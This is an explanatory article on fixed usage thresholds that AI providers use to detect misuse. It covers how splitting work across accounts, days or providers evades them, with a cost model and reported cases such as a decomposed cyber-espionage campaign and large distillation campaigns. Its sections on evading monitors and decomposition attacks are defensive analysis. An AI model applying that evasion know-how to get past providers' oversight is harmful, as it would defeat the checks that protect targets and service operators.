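# Static usage thresholds for detecting AI misuse, and evasion by splitting requests

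## What a static usage threshold is

Companies that run AI models as a service monitor how customers use them, partly to catch people using them for fraud, hacking or weapons work. One of the simplest tools for this is a static usage threshold, a limit fixed in advance that triggers a flag, a report or a block when some measured quantity of use exceeds it. Banks, pharmacies, tax offices and network operators have long used similar limits. The usual objection is that a user can split one task into pieces that each stay below the limit. How serious this objection is depends on the threshold's design.

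### The five parts

Every usage threshold has a measure (what the monitor counts), a unit of account (whose use it adds up, such as a conversation, an account, a person or a payment method), a window (the period over which it adds), a limit, and an action that follows when the total passes the limit. As a formula:

flag u if M(u, W) > T

Here u is the unit of account, M(u, W) is the measure summed over everything u did in window W, and T is the limit.

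Few public AI examples specify all five parts. Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring logs, publishes one for customers of Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon rents out its own and other companies' models. Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* (2024) uses the user ID as its unit. Every ten minutes, it calculates three figures for each user over the last 60 minutes: the number of requests, the length of the longest prompt and the average length of the responses. Lengths are measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A user who made more than 10 requests, with a longest prompt above 5,000 tokens and an average response above 500, triggers a medium-severity alert. An analyst then reads the account's recent prompts and responses and can limit or disable the account.

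All three conditions have to hold at once, so neither ten enormous prompts in an hour nor a thousand short ones raise an alert. One of the three figures is a maximum and another is an average, so M in the formula stands for whatever summary of the window the designer picked, not necessarily a total. The query ends by multiplying the three figures into a risk score and dropping every user who scores 10 or less. This last step removes no one, because anyone who has passed the first three limits already scores more than 55.

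### Size, frequency and pattern

A threshold can apply to the size, frequency or pattern of use, the same three terms that appear in the American drug-control rule on suspicious orders. Elastic's 5,000-token prompt limit applies to size. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* rule applies to frequency, counting how often one user triggers a customer's guardrails (filters that block chosen topics or harmful content) within a session.

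Pattern is the loosest of the three, because someone has to decide beforehand which combination of acts looks wrong. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores customers for signs of abuse. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, repeated attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, known as jailbreak attempts, raise the score because they suggest intent. Sometimes the pattern is the only evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing an interface or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single click looks the same in both cases.

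### Rate limits, classifier scores and compute thresholds

Three other kinds of limit are easy to confuse with a usage threshold.

A usage threshold treats heavy use as evidence about the user. It differs from a rate limit, which caps requests or tokens per minute so that one customer can't use up the capacity others need. A customer who reaches a rate limit gets an error, waits and tries again, and nobody concludes anything about their intentions. The same count can be used for both purposes. Elastic, for example, says that a match on its token rule can indicate an overloaded system or someone extracting data.

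A content classifier is a model that scores one prompt or response at a time for harmful content, and the service blocks whatever scores above a cut-off. Azure does this in real time, using what Microsoft's *Data privacy* calls "configured thresholds". Microsoft's *Content filter* describes behaviour monitoring as an addition to the filter. In practice, providers combine the classifier with a usage threshold. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sorts each request by risk and acts when an organisation repeatedly hits the high levels. The usage threshold then applies to the total of the classifier's hits, so requests that the classifier scores as harmless add nothing to the count, however many a user sends.

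Compute thresholds in law apply to developers. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That figure doesn't measure what users do with the model after it is trained.

### Fixed or moving limits, and how much a monitor remembers

A static threshold T is a constant, while an adaptive limit changes with data such as an account's own past use or the behaviour of similar accounts. A tool that Microsoft (2024) released for administrators of Azure models has a version of each. It gives every user an abuse score, then flags either the users whose scores pass a fixed threshold or the N users with the highest scores. With a fixed threshold, the number of flags may range from none in a quiet week to thousands in a bad one. Taking the top N always produces N flags, even when nobody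 did anything wrong.

A limit that staff reset by hand every few months is still static rather than adaptive, because it stays fixed between resets. This is true even if the provider warns, as OpenAI does, that its enforcement criteria may change as usage changes and new models come out.

A monitor can also be stateless, meaning that it judges each request or conversation alone. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a paper on attackers who spread one job over many accounts, describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model reads the incoming request together with the conversation so far and rates its suspiciousness from 0 to 1. The paper contrasts this with a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to judge later ones.

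A usage threshold falls between the two. It stores only one or two numbers per user, and loses them as the window moves on. Elastic's rule records that a user made twelve requests, but not what they were for. Other tools retain much more, including monitors that combine evidence from several accounts. Anthropic built *Clio* (2024) to summarise use across many conversations, and has used it to find coordinated misuse that no single conversation reveals.

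Remembering past requests also requires storing them, and customers with confidential data often want nothing stored. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so that it can run automated checks after the event. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic that a classifier has already flagged. Under the second arrangement, a request that looked harmless when it arrived can't be re-read a week later, when another request might have changed its meaning. Some customers have an agreement under which the provider retains nothing. For them, OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests to its most capable cybersecurity models, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

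### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service has one million accounts and 100 of them are misusing it. The base rate, the share of all accounts that are misusing the service, is 0.01%. The service sets a usage limit that flags 80 of those 100 accounts, so its recall is 80%. The limit also flags 0.5% of the legitimate accounts, which is its false positive rate.

There are 999,900 legitimate accounts, though, and 0.5% of them is about 5,000. The service ends up with some 5,080 flags, of which 80 are correct, or about 1.6%. In general, with base rate p, recall r and false positive rate f:

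share of flags that are correct = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If recall stayed the same in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.008% for half of the flags to be correct. Raising the limit lowers the false positive rate, but it usually also misses more of the 100 misusing accounts. The base rate matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million accounts were misusing the service, the same limit would produce 8,000 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so about 62% would be correct. A fixed limit may therefore work tolerably against common abuse such as spam but still be a poor basis for automatic bans for misuse as rare as weapons work.

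A flag that is right 1.6% of the time still has some value because it narrows the search from a million accounts to about 5,000, and an account in that group is more than 150 times as likely to be misusing the service as one picked at random. Such a flag can justify only a closer look, so the definition of a threshold should include the action that a flag triggers. Providers tend to start with mild actions. OpenAI may first delay a response while it runs further checks, and it stresses in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of these checks does not by itself mean it has found a violation. Microsoft puts flagged material through a second review, mostly automated and sometimes human, and usually gives the customer a chance to explain.

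Real error rates are hard to find. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, and expects them to affect "only a small portion of traffic". Elastic lists authorised heavy use as the known false positive of its token rule. The largest published numbers are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which reports that from January to June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but this is not a false positive rate. The bans were for all reasons, including use from countries where Anthropic offers no service, and the number of appeals was only about 3.5% of the number of bans. A false positive rate would also need the number of legitimate accounts as its denominator, which the published figures do not include.

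### Why providers use fixed limits, and what they publish

With error rates like those in the example, fixed limits are appealing mostly because they cost little to run. Elastic's query needs only a user ID and two token counts from each request, and doesn't use the text. By contrast, one of the monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) asks a language model for five verdicts on each message it judges, allowing up to 400 tokens per answer. That may be affordable for a sample of suspicious traffic, but it is very expensive for every request on a large service.

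Fixed limits are also quick to apply and easy to explain. An analyst can tell a customer which figure passed which limit, and an auditor who runs the same query on the same logs will get the same list of users. A language model, by contrast, can score the same text differently on two readings, which is presumably why the benchmark averages five scores. Customers can also set up simple alerts themselves. AWS advises them to log request volumes and rejection rates and set alerts for when a figure passes a threshold.

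The explainability is worth less when the limit is secret, and the large providers publish no numerical limits for their own misuse monitoring. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings for API customers (developers who connect their own software to the model) to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" and leaves it there. Set against the five parts, the public descriptions look like this:

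| Source | Measure | Unit of account | Window | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Requests, longest prompt, average response | User ID | Last 60 minutes | 10 requests, 5,000 tokens, 500 tokens | Alert to an analyst |
| OpenAI, general checks | High-risk requests | Organisation, or end user with an ID | No figure | "Repeatedly" | Error and warning, then loss of access |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Suspicious activity | Organisation, or end user with an ID | No figure | "Defined thresholds" | Temporary loss of access |
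| Anthropic | Policy violations | Whole API account | No figure | No figure | Warning |
| Microsoft | Frequency and severity of harmful content, signs of intent | Customer | No figure | No figure | Email, then possible suspension |

OpenAI says that its general checks usually leave seven days between a warning and the loss of access. It does not specify the period over which it counts high-risk requests.

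The word "threshold" does not establish that these limits are static. Microsoft's score takes in trends and urgency as well as counts, and any of the companies could be adjusting its limits automatically. Threat reports also describe other methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to resale networks, then tries to trace them to a particular organisation. Arguments against static thresholds therefore apply directly to rules like Elastic's, but they apply to the providers' own systems only to the extent that those systems rely on fixed counts, which outsiders cannot determine.

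Companies are more forthcoming about the unit of account, since they need their customers' help with it. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that a business building an app on its models attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every request. If the business sends no identifier, the whole organisation can lose access because of one user's repeated violations. Anthropic also makes user IDs optional, and says in *API safeguards tools* that it can pinpoint violations more precisely when customers send them. If a business sends no IDs, a thousand users of its app count as one unit, and a person who uses two such apps counts as part of two units.

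## How splitting and spacing defeat a fixed limit

A user can split a large job across several accounts or spread it over a period longer than any monitoring window. Either method keeps every figure that the monitor calculates small.

### Ways to split

Someone can get a 20,000-token document past the 5,000-token prompt limit in Elastic's rule by splitting by request, sending it as five prompts of 4,000 tokens. This works because the rule checks the size of the largest prompt. If it added up all the tokens in the hour, the five prompts would still total 20,000 and splitting the document would not help.

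Spacing requests out also evades a limit on their total. A user who sends one request every seven minutes makes at most nine in any hour, which is below Elastic's limit of 10, but more than 200 in a day. Ten accounts can send more than 2,000 a day this way without any change in each account's request rate.

A user can also split requests across providers, so no single company has them all. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that spread traffic over Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. The companies can calculate the total only by comparing records, which is one reason Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers.

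### Volume and decomposition

Some misuse is harmful because of the number of similar requests involved. The usual example is distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on another model's answers. The lab may collect millions of answers, so losing any one of them would hardly matter.

Decomposition splits a task into different requests, each supplying a necessary part. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, set three conditions for it. The service refuses the whole task when asked directly, the attacker's own model can't complete the task without the service, and that model can break the task into requests that a monitor would allow if it saw each one alone. Their 91 test tasks were split into 365 pieces, about four per task.

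An attacker who splits a task into four requests won't exceed any usage limit that is loose enough for ordinary customers. The attacker may still use several accounts, but only as a precaution against a monitor that reads requests together. Counting classifier hits doesn't help either, because each request looks harmless. A fixed limit can catch some high-volume misuse, so most of what follows is about volume.

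### The argument and its weak points

The case against static thresholds has four premises:

1. The user knows the limit or can infer it.
2. The user can carry out the misuse in pieces that stay below the limit.
3. Extra accounts and extra days are cheap.
4. The monitor does not add the pieces up.

If all four premises hold, a determined user can finish the job at a price they are willing to pay without the limit flagging any account, because each account stays below T in every window. The dispute is over whether the premises hold for a particular service.

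Providers are open about their rate limits but keep their misuse limits secret. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* explains that a customer who exceeds a rate limit gets an error naming the limit and the time to wait, and on the AWS version of the service every response includes the number of requests remaining. Users learn nothing from a misuse flag that only an analyst sees, and a ban that arrives a week later doesn't show them which act caused it.

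This objection is weaker when the monitor blocks requests immediately. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a simulated attacker that learned only from which requests got through had a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that kept to a fixed approach. A user may not need to know the exact limit anyway. A limit has to be above ordinary use to avoid flagging ordinary customers, so an account that sends no more than a typical one will stay under almost any limit. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested this by adding 50 accounts to logs of real chats. The accounts were jointly copying a model, and each was as busy as a typical account that week. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught essentially none of these campaigns.

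Some jobs don't divide well. An agent looking for a vulnerability in a network needs to know what it has already tried, and a fresh account starts without that knowledge. Someone also has to plan the pieces and combine the answers, which may take the skill the user lacks. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* reports experiments in which a weaker model filled this role. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it handed out pieces to copies of GPT-5.2 that never saw the whole task. A stronger planner would presumably solve more.

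Splitting requests takes more accounts, and spacing them out takes more time. The provider can make accounts harder to open. According to the identity company Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie. But Anthropic also found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those that Anthropic banned. A customer of such a reseller doesn't have to open any accounts and pays only a share of what they cost. Delay can also be a problem for an attacker, for instance if the target is about to patch its software.

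The most serious objection is that a monitor could add up all the requests in a high-volume job, which would make the user's other advantages nearly worthless. Providers do connect accounts. Anthropic noticed that accounts it attributes to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, shared payment methods and sent their traffic in coordinated bursts. Even without such clues, a monitor can look for groups of accounts whose requests shift to the same topics at the same time. Khilar built several such monitors, which caught undisguised campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks.

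But in those tests, the 50 colluding accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all the accounts monitored. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both detected the campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would make up 0.05%. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a user who has removed the obvious links between their accounts and whose accounts are a tiny share of those on a large service.

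### Accounts times days

A simple model shows how much a limit costs someone who splits a high-volume job. The job needs Q requests, and the limit is T requests per account per day. A user with a accounts who works for n days can send at most a·n·T requests without a flag, so

a · n ≥ Q/T

Q/T is the number of account-days that the job needs. If each account costs k and each day of delay costs d, the user pays ka + dn. There is no point in buying more account-days than necessary, so n = Q/(T·a), and the total becomes

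C(a) = k·a + d·Q/(T·a)

The first term rises with every extra account and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at a = √(d·Q/(k·T)) accounts and n = √(k·Q/(d·T)) days. The least cost is

C = 2√(k·d·Q/T)

A job of 10,000 requests under a limit of 100 per account per day requires 100 account-days (Q/T = 100). If an account costs $5 and a day of delay costs the user $20 (both figures are invented), the cheapest plan is 20 accounts for 5 days, which costs $100 for accounts and $100 for delay. Halving the limit doubles the requirement to 200 account-days. The cheapest plan then uses about 41% more accounts and 41% more days, and the total cost rises from $200 to about $283.

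| Situation | Accounts | Days | Least cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 | $25 |
| Limit of 100 a day | 20 | 5 | $200 |
| Limit halved | about 28 | about 7 | about $283 |
| Limit cut to a quarter | 40 | 10 | $400 |
| Original limit, accounts cost $20 | 10 | 10 | $400 |
| Original limit, all accounts linked | 1 | 100 | $2,005 |
| Original limit, count never resets | 100 | 1 | $520 |

To double the user's costs, then, the service has to cut the limit to a quarter of its current level. Legitimate customers bear that cut in full, because an honest business won't spread its work over 40 accounts to avoid a flag. How many of them it affects depends on how their use is distributed. If the number of legitimate accounts above the limit doubles whenever the limit halves, this cut would turn the 5,000 false flags in the earlier example into 20,000. The user who splits requests would pay only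 $200 more, and may hardly notice.

Quadrupling the price of an account raises the splitter's costs as much as cutting the limit to a quarter, and an honest customer pays the higher price only once. The service can also apply the tighter limit only to new accounts. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that some new organisations start below the standard limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and that their limits rise as they build a history. If new accounts got a quarter of the standard limit, a splitter relying on them would need 400 account-days and pay $400, while established customers' limits would stay the same.

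### What a limit still achieves

Without a limit, the same job takes one account and one day, and costs $25. The original limit makes it eight times as expensive, even though it never flags anyone who splits the work well. Someone who values the job at $100 will either give up or exceed the limit and get flagged. In this example, most of the deterrence comes from having a limit, and much less from halving it.

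In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) develop this reasoning further for a hypothetical AI assistant. They assume that safeguards make a novice's route to causing harm longer but don't otherwise change it. After a given number of successful requests, the novice has the same chance of success as without safeguards, but has also taken time to evade them. The developer then compares the time the longer route takes with estimates of how much time novices are willing to put in. Risk falls because more novices give up before they are able to cause harm.

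The proposal also suggests how to measure something like k. One red team, a group that the developer pays to attack the safeguards, tries to get harmful requests answered. Another works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks after a ban. Each time the system would have banned a member of the first team, the developer adds that time to the team's total. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. For the typical four-piece task above, a limit on volume adds no delay.

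Well-funded users are not always careful, either. Anthropic (2026) attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba a distillation campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. Khilar thinks monitors that simply count each account's use can detect campaigns of this kind. By contrast, the 5,380 accounts that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, another Chinese lab, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days. That is fewer than six per account per day, which a usage limit could hardly flag without flagging normal customers too. At that rate, the Alibaba campaign would have needed more than half a million accounts at its peak.

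These figures are averages, so a few of Moonshot's accounts may have been very busy. They also come from campaigns that Anthropic discovered, and the company describes the cases it publishes as notable and not typical of misuse. They can't show how many users stayed below every limit and went unnoticed.

### Where the model fails

The formula contains a square root because the user can trade accounts against days. If the service can tell that all the accounts belong to one person, extra accounts don't help, and the job takes 100 days and costs $2,005. If the count for each account never resets, waiting doesn't help, so the user needs 100 accounts at once and pays $520. Halving the limit nearly doubles the cost in both cases, to $4,005 and $1,020 respectively. A service that can link accounts or keep a running total therefore makes its existing limit more expensive to evade.

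Partial linkage gives the user a reason to use fewer accounts. Suppose each account has an independent 2% chance of discovery, and one discovery exposes all the others. With 20 accounts, the chance that they are all exposed is about 33%. With 5 accounts it is about 10%, but the work then takes 20 days and costs $425. The model leaves out this risk, so it produces a higher number of accounts than a cautious user would want.

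It also assumes that the user knows T. A user who doesn't has to leave a margin. One who stays at half the limit pays as much as if the service had halved it, and one who stays at a tenth pays about $632. Keeping T secret can therefore make splitting as expensive as a tighter limit would, without flagging any more legitimate customers.

The model also treats requests as interchangeable, so that 20 accounts can work side by side, but extra accounts are little use when each step depends on the previous answer. The cost of delay may vary from day to day. A user with a fixed deadline can't work past it, and must respond to any cut in the limit by adding accounts. Account prices may also change, falling with automation or rising as usable identities run out.

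Q may not be fixed either if the user has to disguise the requests as well as spread them. In the model, an attacker who fills half of every account's traffic with innocent requests doubles Q and pays 41% more. Khilar measured a related loss by training a small model on the answers from each simulated campaign and testing it on school mathematics. Replacing half of the requests with ordinary ones, while keeping the total constant, reduced the small model's improvement by 24% to 48%. The campaigns that escaped every monitor produced at most 42% of the improvement from an undisguised campaign. These results come from one small student model and one benchmark, and the loss disappeared when the student already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format.

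## Reported cases of misuse spread across AI accounts

Most public information about splitting on AI services comes from the companies' reports about their own customers. Anthropic's reports are the most useful here because they often give the number of requests, the number of accounts and the dates. Readers can use these figures to calculate the average account's request rate and judge whether a per-account limit could have caught it.

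### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state was attacking about 30 companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group had built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and handed them to separate Claude agents. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests.

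This attack used decomposition, but with far more requests than the four-piece tasks that Sun and colleagues tested. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's announcement originally said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day.) Splitting the work hid its purpose from anyone who read a single task but did not hide the volume of requests, and Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

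A frequency limit might have caught this campaign, because two requests a second make 7,200 an hour, more than any person could type. But a programming agent doing legitimate work can also outpace a person, and Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts sent the requests, how long the peak lasted or whether a fixed limit triggered the detection. Detection also came after the group had launched its attacks, and Anthropic spent another ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

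Splitting the work this way took skill. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says the framework was the hardest part of the system to build and that people had to build it. He also estimates that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people. Once the framework existed, an operator only had to enter a new target, so the group had to do most of the work of splitting tasks only once.

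### The distillation campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer), and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, over periods that Anthropic didn't give.

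Usage varied widely around the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. It also used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

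A larger accusation followed in June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a letter in which Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

The numbers in Anthropic's September report were several times higher. The report covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For May to July, it attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributes over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. At least 122 million of Alibaba's exchanges must have come after 5 June, unless Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to the company.

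According to Anthropic, some of this traffic consisted of real customers' questions, which Moonshot and DeepSeek received for their own models but forwarded to Claude. They passed off Claude's answers as their own and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. This weakens the penalty that Khilar measured for padding a campaign with innocent requests, because a lab that forwards its customers' requests gets varied, ordinary-looking traffic without inventing any, and can both sell the answers and train on them.

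A lab may not need to send the requests itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. It also says that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company to collect its customers' exchanges. Usage limits cannot detect this kind of data collection if each customer uses Claude at a normal rate.

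### Average use per account

Rearranging the earlier condition a·n ≥ Q/T gives T ≥ Q/(a·n). Q/(a·n) is a campaign's average daily use per account, so any limit below it must flag at least one account on at least one day.

| Campaign | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
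| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | Over 3 million | 273 | 10 | About 1,100 |

Xiaomi is an electronics company that also trains AI models, and Zhipu is an AI lab that does business abroad as Z.ai. The Zhipu figure is the least certain because Anthropic ties the 273 accounts to one operation within the campaign. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in that operation. If the 273 accounts handled only those exchanges, the average falls to about 280 exchanges per account per day.

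Real campaigns do not divide requests perfectly evenly among accounts. Moonshot's accounts together sent about 30,000 requests a day, so at most 300 of them could have reached 100 requests on an average day, and only if the other 5,080 sent nothing. Each account may also have been active only briefly before Anthropic banned it. Even if every account sent all its requests in a single day, the average would be 56 requests per account for Moonshot and about 270 for Xiaomi.

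A bigger problem is that these figures may leave out some of what the accounts did. Resellers mix requests from many customers, and Anthropic found that some accounts carrying Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A usage limit would count all of an account's requests, but each row of the table counts only those Anthropic attributed to one company. The Moonshot row also covers only one episode. If the same 5,380 accounts had carried all 23 million of Moonshot's exchanges from May to July, each account would have averaged about 46 a day. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts that larger total involved.

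### Which campaigns a per-account limit could have caught

Moonshot's average of about six requests a day looks like ordinary use, and Xiaomi's average of 13, about one every two hours, is hardly more conspicuous. Elastic's limit of 10 requests an hour would not catch either of these, or Alibaba's spring average of about one an hour.

Alibaba on its peak day and Zhipu look different, averaging about 36 and 46 requests an hour over 24 hours, so both would pass the request-count part of Elastic's rule. A person typing into a chat window is unlikely to send 860 messages in a day. But an API account may belong to a business with thousands of users, and one programming agent can send hundreds of requests in an afternoon. A limit of 500 requests a day could therefore work for personal accounts, or for new accounts with no sign of a business behind them. Applied to all accounts, it would flag many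 legitimate companies, though Anthropic doesn't publish the figures that would show how many.

Alibaba could also have adapted to a limit of 500 requests a day per account by spreading its 3 million daily requests across 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Anthropic had already counted almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days in the spring, so Alibaba could probably have found another 2,500 without much difficulty. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A limit of 100 a day would have been harder to evade because it would have required 30,000 accounts at once, but it would also have flagged more honest customers.

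Three other cases in the September report show how much detection depends on the unit over which usage is counted. In one, a single account was a reseller's relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. Anthropic was concerned about a grant application for poxvirus research, which one of those customers wrote in about an hour. A volume limit would probably have flagged the account for heavy use, but the flag would not have shown an analyst which of the customers or requests mattered.

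In another case, hackers stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have counted as the company's own under any limit. Tighter limits for new accounts would not have helped, because the company's account was already established.

A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 fake dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks of April 2026, using what Anthropic calls throwaway organisations. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many organisations shared the traffic, so the average number of messages per organisation can't be calculated.

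### The signals that revealed the campaigns

In February, besides the shared payment methods and synchronised timing of the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek, Anthropic described two other main signals:

- Repeated prompt structure can expose a campaign when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.
- Request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

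Anthropic also compared IP addresses and infrastructure, in some cases received confirmation from other companies, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that lab's public product plans.

A rule that counts one account's requests cannot detect these signals, which appear only when someone compares accounts with each other or with outside information. Cross-account monitors make such comparisons, and spreading work evenly may even help them, because the even spread that keeps every account below a limit also makes the accounts resemble one another. Anthropic interpreted DeepSeek's matching traffic patterns as load balancing, in which the lab divided work among its accounts, partly to avoid detection.

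However, Anthropic presents several of these signals as grounds for attributing a campaign to a lab, not necessarily as what first drew its attention. A simple count of prompts may have done that in some cases, since the company says their volume, as well as their structure and focus, differed from normal use. The public account is therefore good evidence that links between accounts helped identify who was behind a campaign, but weaker evidence that usage limits played no part.

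The same signals will not always be present. The first pool of accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses, all of which remove obvious links between accounts. The same prompt is also less likely to recur thousands of times among forwarded customer requests.

### Reports from OpenAI, Google and Cisco

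OpenAI has published cases involving groups of accounts, though with less detail about volume. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer to target men in Indonesia. OpenAI doesn't give the number of accounts or requests. The scammers did little to hide, and some described themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A monitor could catch that in a single conversation without counting requests or accounts.

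The same report describes an operation that OpenAI could see only in part. A user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI notes that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

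OpenAI and Google support Anthropic's general claim about distillation but not its specific numbers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission, and Anthropic notes that Google published an account of distillation attacks in 2026. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that the three companies have agreed to share information about such attempts. Their similar claims make it less likely that Anthropic has mistaken ordinary traffic for distillation, but all three compete with the accused labs.

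Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported on 4 August 2026 that criminals had got past the safety controls of commercial AI tools by dividing harmful work across sessions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. The researchers used logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, so the evidence doesn't depend on an AI company's account of its own customers. However, hackers who expose their logs are probably less careful than most, and logs from a hacker's computer don't show what the provider noticed afterwards.

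### Replies and competing interests

The accused labs have said little. None of the three named in February had answered publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. In June, Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. For *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, the newspaper's reporters, Chen and Zhang (2026), interviewed Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. He argued that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese competitors. He is not neutral either, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime too.

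After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that such accusations had "no factual or legal basis". No lab has therefore published a rival explanation of the accounts, though declining to comment is not an admission.

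Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, had accused Moonshot in July of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model. Outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for this, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Anthropic's own September report gives the claim little support. According to the report, Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different class of model, and the lab that tried to exploit Fable was Zhipu.

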